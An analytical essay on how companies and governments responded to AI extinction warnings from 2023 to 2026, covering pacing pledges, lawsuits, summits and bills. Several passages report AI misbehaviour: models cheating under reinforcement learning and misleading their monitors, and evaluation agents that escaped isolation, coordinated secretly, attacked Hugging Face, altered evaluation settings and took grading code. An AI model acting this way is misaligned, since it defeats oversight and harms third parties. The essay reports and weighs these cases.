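Anthropic partly met that challenge. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

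He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. This was a small, experimental version of the 60-to-90-day wait he wanted Congress to impose on everyone.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, modeled what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026) published the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

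| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

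The six-week delay has an estimated effect of only two or three days because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods during the delay and use them when the run begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimates for the waiting periods are larger because he assumes that companies repeat the wait with each new AI model. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

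Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. They point out that researchers can keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and that it is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped for one or two extra years, and the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is about a third of one year.

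The critics who find this inadequate take the danger seriously. Lifland welcomes most of Amodei's legislative proposals but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving toward an invisible cliff at 90 kilometers an hour and proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he raised the proposed speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

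The two-to-three-day estimate covers only the change in when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's stated aim was to improve this particular model's security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. If thieves would otherwise have copied the weights, the delay might matter much more than the estimate suggests.

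Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be giving up nearly half. But Anthropic can recover some of the lost time through the research it continues, which makes the delay a smaller setback for the company and is also why it does so little to postpone danger. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought that moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety was another real sacrifice. It probably is, since those researchers could have been improving the next product.

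The delay fits sincerity better than hype, because a company inventing a danger for publicity would not need to hold up a model. But one would expect someone who thought the model was likely to kill everybody to do much more than delay it. Amodei does not believe this. He thinks careful developers can make the risks "very small", calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

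### Employees who doubt that their models are safe to release

Six days before the second essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

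According to the sources, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also rewards it for cheating when cheating earns a higher score. The sources also said that researchers used to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering, but the most advanced models were writing less of it and sometimes gave their monitors misleading explanations.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company might hold back even when that was expensive, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model.

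A report that a company's secret models are too powerful to sell could be very good advertising, but this one also included complaints that hurt the companies. Several employees said executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks, and people with direct knowledge feared that their bosses would choose profit over safety. These complaints make it unlikely that the executives planned the story. They also suggest that arguments about whether "the companies" are sincere overlook disagreements among the people who work there.

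Worried employees are more likely to call a reporter, so two dozen anonymous sources can't show what most employees think. The companies could still benefit from the proposal to keep their best models internal. A company would lose sales of a model but could use it for research, and Mills reports that it might sell products based on the model's work without giving customers the model itself.

### Bills and election money

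The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 was a good test of the capture claim, because it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and so would have affected mainly the largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. That was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony but is harder to reconcile with his position in 2025.

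In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed another California bill, which would require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill's heaviest duties fell on the biggest companies, which counts against regulatory capture. But Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it, because it already published such plans and the law would make its competitors do so too.

The companies also differed over preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That June Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ban on state regulation because Congress would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones. In November 2026 he went further, arguing that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas,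 and that companies should remain liable in court for harm caused by carelessness even when they have complied with every safety law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

The strongest evidence against the capture claim, as it applies to Anthropic, is that Amodei did not ask for one national rulebook or protection from lawsuits. A large company that wrote its own regulations would ask for both in return. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety efforts are badly inadequate, agreed with Amodei on both points. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Amodei also argued repeatedly in an essay that January for lighter burdens on small companies that are not building the most advanced systems.

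Some of Anthropic's other requests are easier to explain by self-interest. Willison (2026) quotes the company that summer denying it had ever advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download, while calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Stopping it might keep dangerous abilities away from careless developers, and would certainly protect Anthropic's work from being copied.

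Political donations show the split within the industry most clearly. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta soon began putting tens of millions of dollars into its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and is unrelated to the polling company Public First.

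In these early commitments, opponents of strict rules had at least five dollars for every dollar Anthropic gave. Brockman donated his own money, which does not commit OpenAI, but it went to people fighting the kind of state laws that Amodei wanted to preserve. Company leaders would not be paying to elect politicians who oppose regulation if every company were using fear to obtain it. The claim of regulatory capture therefore fits the industry as a whole badly. It could still be true of Anthropic, whose donation helps candidates likely to support the rules it prefers, although the company's position on liability makes that less likely.

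### Share prices and public offerings

The hype claim implies that investors respond well to warnings. September's share prices are a poor test of this, because Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies critics most often accuse of hype, had no publicly traded shares at the time. Lennard noted that AI shares fell during the wave of warnings, but those shares belonged to other companies, some of which would lose business in a slowdown.

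The public offerings are a little more informative. On the day Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, Fortune released an interview in which he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If he meant it, he gave up or postponed an enormous sale of shares for safety. But a company that wasn't ready to sell would also welcome a respectable reason to wait, as Haoran suspected, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

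Anthropic's shares began trading about two months after Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might take over the internet, and less than two weeks before he announced the training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The warning evidently didn't frighten investors away. That is compatible with the claim that warnings help to sell AI whatever the speaker intends, but investors may have bought the shares because of Anthropic's revenue and in spite of the warning. From November 30 onward, anyone could check how Anthropic's share price moved after a warning, although a fall that day could have been a reaction to the training delay.

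The money at stake strengthens both motives. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to hopes for AI. An executive would therefore have good reason to keep quiet about slowing down if they doubted the danger, and to slow down as little as possible even if they believed in it.

### The antitrust suit

Six days after the leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would give subscribers less for their money. They cite as evidence the endorsements of September 12 and the July statement, in which senior employees acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone.

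American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly can look much like a promise to produce less. Each company is free to slow down by itself. The plaintiffs say they don't object to that or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to the "shortcut" of an agreement among the companies, which they call illegal.

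The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Competitors may lawfully reach the same decision separately, and three executives praising an essay on the same day falls far short of a contract. None of them named a speed or a date, and Hassabis said the details still needed working out. The suit does not require the plaintiffs to deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

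Even a weak lawsuit can discourage the cooperation that the companies say they need. Suppose two companies both believe that six months of extra safety work would be wise. If one stops alone, it may lose customers to the other, so each will stop only if it knows the other will too. They have to talk to know that, and their lawyers will tell them that talking is risky. The companies can therefore meet Sacks's challenge to slow down voluntarily more easily for six weeks than for a year.

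Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination among AI companies were "legally challenging" and would require government support. He thought the government would not have to take part in the companies' discussions, but that it would help if officials mediated or at least enabled them.

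## How governments responded to warnings from 2023 to 2025

Extinction warnings reached the US Senate and the British prime minister within months of the pause letter, and the California legislature the following year. Officials took the warnings seriously but usually did less than the people giving them wanted. Officials were also making policy on present harms, so their decisions are a test of whether the warnings distracted them from those harms.

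### The Senate hearings and Biden's executive order

A Senate subcommittee held hearings on AI two weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction came out and eight weeks after. The witnesses at the first, in May 2023, were Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and voice-cloning fraud, and said job losses were perhaps the biggest nightmare. Altman proposed licensing, while Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023), a memo by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the senators' main concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs.

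The witnesses in July were Amodei, Bengio and Russell, who had all signed the extinction statement. In the published record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal says that "the science fiction image" of AI out of control had gripped people he met, and that the witnesses' testimony reinforced such fears. He wanted a new agency that would also fund research on countermeasures, for example against systems that resist being switched off.

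The second hearing also covered present harms. Blumenthal raised job losses again, and Amy Klobuchar raised fake election advertisements. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and submitted a newspaper article about the toll on people who clean up ChatGPT's output. Amodei's written testimony covered bias and privacy as well as threats to humanity, but he spent his opening remarks on the danger that AI would help people misuse biology.

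*Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk* describes the amount of time the hearing spent on existential risk as surprising. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, gives a different impression and begins with election security. The change between May and July fits the critics' claim that warnings take up lawmakers' time. However, the subcommittee had also invited different witnesses, and Russell was always likely to talk about control.

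Congress passed no general AI law after either hearing, and President Biden acted without Congress on October 30, 2023. The purpose clause of Biden (2023), *Executive Order 14110*, lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. The order had sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. It also required developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government, and its list of dangerous abilities included evading human control through deception.

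Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of the relevant federal law, notes that President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended both the order's directions on discrimination and its reporting rules for powerful models. Three days later, a new White House order directed officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

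Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May 2023. He chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly called for a slower race toward "God-like AI", to lead a government taskforce on the most advanced models. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on October 26, Sunak quoted the whole extinction statement. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that he did not want to be "alarmist", but argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of a danger.

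Sunak responded by funding expertise. He turned the taskforce, into which Britain had put £100 million, into the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for the government. He refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A week later, at a summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint declaration and backed a scientific report led by Bengio. The United States announced its own institute at the summit, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up others over the following year.

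Two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations and individuals told Sunak that he was missing an opportunity. They included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and union federations representing many millions of workers. In their letter, quoted in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), they called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote existential risks from systems built by the companies seeking to shape the rules. They wanted attention and an equal say for people fired by an algorithm or unfairly assessed for a loan because of their postcode.

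In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organizers said they had limited the event to about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. They said they had chosen two dangers, deliberate misuse and loss of control, because these needed an urgent international conversation. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and in Britain to the government's plans for AI regulation.

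Governments offered some protection against AI's present harms through international agreements. In September 2024 Britain, the United States and the EU signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. Britain's own plans offered less to a worker fired by an algorithm, because they relied on existing regulators and proposed no new AI law. Rishi Sunak was as reluctant to regulate present harms as he was to regulate superintelligence.

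The letter's complaint about exclusion became partly outdated when some civil society groups attended the summit. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, had warned that the summit might leave out civil society. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, he suggested election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labor rights and privacy as other priorities. During the event, he told PoliticsHome that the range of voices had "pleasantly surprised" him. In *Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the US digital rights group CDT, the civil society groups that attended urged governments to regulate established harms first. The chair's statement, published by the UK government, reports substantive discussion of threats to democracy, human rights and equality.

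Governments treated present harms and catastrophic risks differently in the final text, though. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" and affirms the urgency of addressing them, but its joint agenda of research, testing and further summits covers only the most advanced models. Governments acknowledged present harms but set up and staffed new institutions for catastrophic risks, which supports the complaint better than the guest list does.

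### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 was the closest any American government had come to turning the warnings into binding law. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down any model they controlled. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the developers.

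According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did most large AI companies, though Musk and, more hesitantly, Anthropic supported it. Several prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, and SiliconANGLE's *Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) described the governor as siding with most of Silicon Valley and part of his own party's leadership.

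In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that this could make the public feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even when they did "the most basic functions", and took no account of whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

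Senator Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the governor was criticizing the bill for going both too far and not far enough. He said that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions, since voluntary promises were unenforceable and Congress was paralyzed. Mowshowitz, another supporter of the bill, disputes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its standards were strict. He reads the bill as mostly requiring a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, thanked Newsom and said that the bill would have stifled innovation.

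Bills on present harms did much better that month. Newsom's message says he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days, and it describes proposals on deepfakes, election misinformation, privacy and disruption to jobs. Whatever time legislators spent on SB 1047, they still passed all the bills he signed.

Newsom also asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state on safeguards. Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed that September. The law requires safety plans and incident reports, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation but does not bring back the shutdown requirement.

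The new law still applies to models above a threshold of computation, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's main objection to the 2024 bill was that it regulated by size, so that objection alone cannot explain his veto. The new law's lighter duties probably mattered more. Congress had also gone another year without acting, and he had written in 2024 that federal inaction might justify a California-only law.

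SB 53 does little about discrimination or job losses. Newsom dealt with some present harms separately in October 2025, when he signed a bill on companion chatbots but vetoed one that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. Amnesty and the unions had feared outcomes like this veto. But Newsom's objection, that the bill was too broad and burdensome for businesses, was similar to the one he had made to SB 1047.

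### Paris and the turn to opportunity

Bengio's team published its full scientific report in January 2025, two weeks before the next major summit, in Paris. About 100 experts worked on it. They discussed bias, privacy and jobs alongside biological weapons and loss of control, and recorded that researchers disagreed sharply about how likely loss of control was. Bengio took these findings to the Paris summit, which Amodei and Hassabis also attended.

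The French hosts had already broadened the subject to include work, culture and AI in the public interest. Vice President JD Vance went further, telling the leaders that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also made a version of the capture claim, suggesting that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

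About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. British officials said it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Unions and rights groups had used the same phrase about Bletchley for the opposite reason.

The Paris summit's statement gave more space than the Bletchley Declaration to present harms, including inequality, effects on the labor market and AI's energy use. But it was not binding, and the United States, home to the leading AI companies, did not sign it. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation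 to the most extreme risks.

If the distraction claim is right, present harms should get more attention when officials stop talking about extinction. The Paris statement fits that to some extent, but the institute's new priorities and the repeal of Biden's order do not. Officials in Washington who were impatient with extinction warnings were often just as impatient with rules on bias.

### Money for policy staff

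Concern about extinction also reached Congress through AI fellows. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Politico found fellows working for the three senators closest to Schumer on AI legislation. Another, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Blumenthal. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

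Remco Zwetsloot runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places the fellows. He responded in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), saying that Congress lacked technical staff, that fellows and their host offices chose what to work on, and that Horizon turned away donors who wanted particular policies. One project he mentioned was auditing AI tools for equity.

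This answers the accusation that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows orders, but the program could still have favored one outlook by choosing people who already shared it. Testing that would require comparing the fellows' views and the bills they worked on with those of other technical staff in similar offices, which none of the published accounts does.

Funding for the fellows was small next to corporate lobbying. Open Philanthropy (2022) put $2.87 million into that year's class, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times as much. But the lobbying covered many issues, from taxes to privacy, and a fellow who drafts a senator's memos may have more influence per dollar than a lobbyist.

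The Daily Beast's opinion column *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* makes a similar complaint about the RAND Corporation, a think tank that received money from Open Philanthropy and, according to the column, heavily shaped Biden's order. Even if RAND did steer the order toward catastrophic risks, the order also covered present harms.

By November 2025 Sacks went much further, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI, according to Fortune's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced the money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. He also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

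Much of the money in Weiss-Blatt's total paid for research rather than persuasion, because the total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk. China and the United States also differ in too many ways for the gap in opinion to show the donations' effect. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported thoughtful, nonpartisan work and believed in AI's benefits. The blogger Matthew Adelstein argued more convincingly that most people's fears about AI are not the ones billionaires talk about. YouGov's polls support him, finding that Americans worried far more about deepfakes, privacy and jobs than about extinction.

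### What the laws and orders covered

The texts themselves allow a more direct check on whether lawmakers neglected present harms:

| Text | Present harms | Catastrophic harms | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Discrimination, fraud, privacy, jobs | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | Misuse and loss of control | None |
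| EU AI Act, 2024 | Hiring, credit, policing, surveillance | "Systemic risks" from the largest models | Binding, in stages |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Not directly | Its main subject | Vetoed |
| California's other 2024 AI laws | Deepfakes, elections, privacy | Mostly not | Binding |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Very little | Its main subject | Binding |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Jobs, inequality, energy use | Very little | None |

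The broad texts generally covered both kinds of harm, and California covered them in separate laws. This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the distraction claim, that concern about extinction displaces all other concerns. A weaker version could still be true, because a text can mention discrimination without giving anyone the money or power to do much about it, as happened at Bletchley.

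None of these measures specifically addresses extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Lawmakers seem to have responded to warnings about human extinction with rules about disasters they could more easily imagine and define. A company's safety plan might help prevent both kinds of disaster, but MIRI would not consider any of these laws an adequate response to its warning.

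The EU AI Act is the most useful comparison because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT and the pause letter. The original draft dealt largely with present harms. It banned some kinds of social scoring and set strict rules for AI used in areas such as hiring, lending and policing. During the negotiations, legislators kept these rules despite the alarm of 2023 and added duties for general-purpose models, including a requirement that developers of the most powerful ones assess and reduce systemic risks. The act's preamble lists both loss of control of a model and harmful bias among those risks.

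The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules on hiring, lending and other high-risk uses by up to 16 months, citing missing technical standards and the burden on business. Critics could point to this delay, but companies worried about the cost of compliance are a more likely cause of it than people worried about superintelligence.

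### Sequence, motive and cause

These histories establish the order of events and the reasons officials gave. In one speech, for example, Sunak quoted the extinction statement, cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act, and announced an institute. Links in political history are rarely clearer than this, so the warnings very likely had some influence on the form the institute took.

Stated motives can still be misleading, as Newsom's two decisions on regulating by size suggest. A decision also often has several causes. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. Biden had already seen fake images of himself and heard about voice cloning.

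The larger difficulty is that every government encountered ChatGPT and the warnings together in 2023, so nobody knows whether Sunak would otherwise have held a summit on jobs and bias or no summit at all. The EU's example shows that legislators could keep rules on present harms after the warnings began, but not whether they would have made those rules stronger or brought them into force sooner without the warnings.

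People close to the decisions disagree about how much public warnings mattered. *lukeprog's Quick takes*, by an Open Philanthropy staff member, credits most concrete progress on the worst risks, including the safety institutes and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, to dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years. He thinks "splashy public communications" did much less, but adds that writings on AI risk had influenced many of those people years earlier.

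## How governments responded to the warnings of autumn 2026

The causes of events in autumn 2026 are as hard to separate as they are for 2023. A researcher's resignation on September 8 prompted calls for action in Congress within days, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's computers in July. By early December politicians had given the danger a great deal of attention and proposed many remedies, but almost none of the remedies were binding on AI companies.

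### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to stay inside an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, the AI-sharing platform. METR, the outside evaluator that investigated, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also built on the work of others on July 19 to run commands on the company's own research machines, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

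OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the company rewrote its safety rules afterward and added stronger monitoring. But new details kept coming out. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months. In the second week of September, six research groups said the agents had passed messages through at least ten more sites that OpenAI had not disclosed.

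Until then, people who warned about losing control of AI had mostly asked politicians to imagine it. Now they could point to a case in which hundreds of agents had cooperated to do something illegal that their developers had not asked for. The case is limited evidence for the larger fear, because the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and people stopped them. An attack on a website also reveals little about whether a more capable system would try to take power from humans, or succeed.

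### Coxon's post and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He gave up his equity. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", and suggested a pause in development as a possible solution. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported the resignation nationally the next day. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

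People had left AI companies with warnings before, but this time, unusually, serving employees agreed in public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in the same exchange. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

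These replies are hard to explain as hype, since a company would be unlikely to advertise by having a senior researcher admit that it has no plan. They are weaker evidence of what AI developers in general believe. Coxon wrote about "the people building AI", but the colleagues who backed him in the first days worked at Anthropic, which has attracted people with these fears since its founding. The dates also differed. The end of the decade was about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, and a legislator deciding whether to act that autumn or the following year would want to know which to plan for.

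### Congress in September

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 11 that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Among the Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking", although he had already joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing a bill that would require developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into their systems.

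One lawmaker's reaction is the most direct evidence so far for critics' claim that warnings like Coxon's make policymakers trust the speaker less. The lawmaker, a ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party on a committee), spoke to Solender anonymously. They thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

But the same lawmaker agreed that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, and supported a proposal by Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona for a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to one subject. The lawmaker said it would be "a waste" for each office to have its own staff learn about AI when a select committee could do it for them. So a warning can lead a politician to support a response without persuading them of the danger. The remark is also relevant to the distraction claim, because a separate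 panel would leave the staff of other committees freer to work on other things. This is only one anonymous opinion, though, and nobody has counted how many members share it.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was the quickest to respond. On September 9 he invited all his colleagues to a private briefing, in a letter that mentioned both Coxon's post and "this recent incident", according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The briefing took place a week later, and the announced speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had investigated the break-in. No AI company had a speaker on the list, unlike at the 2023 hearings, where Altman and Amodei testified. Cotra could tell senators what the agents had done, but the list included no prominent skeptic to argue that Hinton and Tegmark were wrong about what it meant.

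Congressional leaders did not share the urgency. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 15 that Hawley and Blumenthal, who had led the Senate's 2023 hearings, were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill. The House then had only four working days left before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centers and gave no sign of wanting anything broader. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

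That week, when the extinction warnings were at their loudest, the only AI measure the Speaker made room for dealt with data centers, which many voters already disliked. Members often discussed the warnings in public statements, but the House spent almost no voting time on them. This counts against the claim that the warnings crowded present harms out of Congress, because the effect should have appeared that week.

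### A ban on superintelligence and some narrower bills

On September 23 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It came closer than any earlier proposal in Congress to what the Future of Life Institute and MIRI had asked for. According to Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

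The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. This pause would have no fixed end, whereas the pause letter of 2023 had asked for six months. Once the rules were written, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get the department's approval before releasing a model. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

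The bill would also forbid systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This clause could matter more than the ban itself. An ability to deceive is harder to measure than the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which are set in arithmetic operations that an inspector can estimate from the chips a company uses. Some models may already have this ability, since employees told Mills that the most advanced ones sometimes gave misleading explanations to their monitors. Read literally, the clause might cover systems built before the bill was proposed.

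Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But the bill divided people who take the danger seriously. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with confronting superintelligence but called for "a more measured approach". Casar also had to answer people who objected to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill directs the new department to pursue such an agreement, though the pause doesn't depend on one.

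Sanders, the senator who did most to publicize extinction warnings, is a small counterexample to the distraction claim because he also worked on who profits from AI. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public investment fund. When he presented the ban in September, he talked about threats to democracy and the financial system as well as catastrophes on the scale of Chernobyl.

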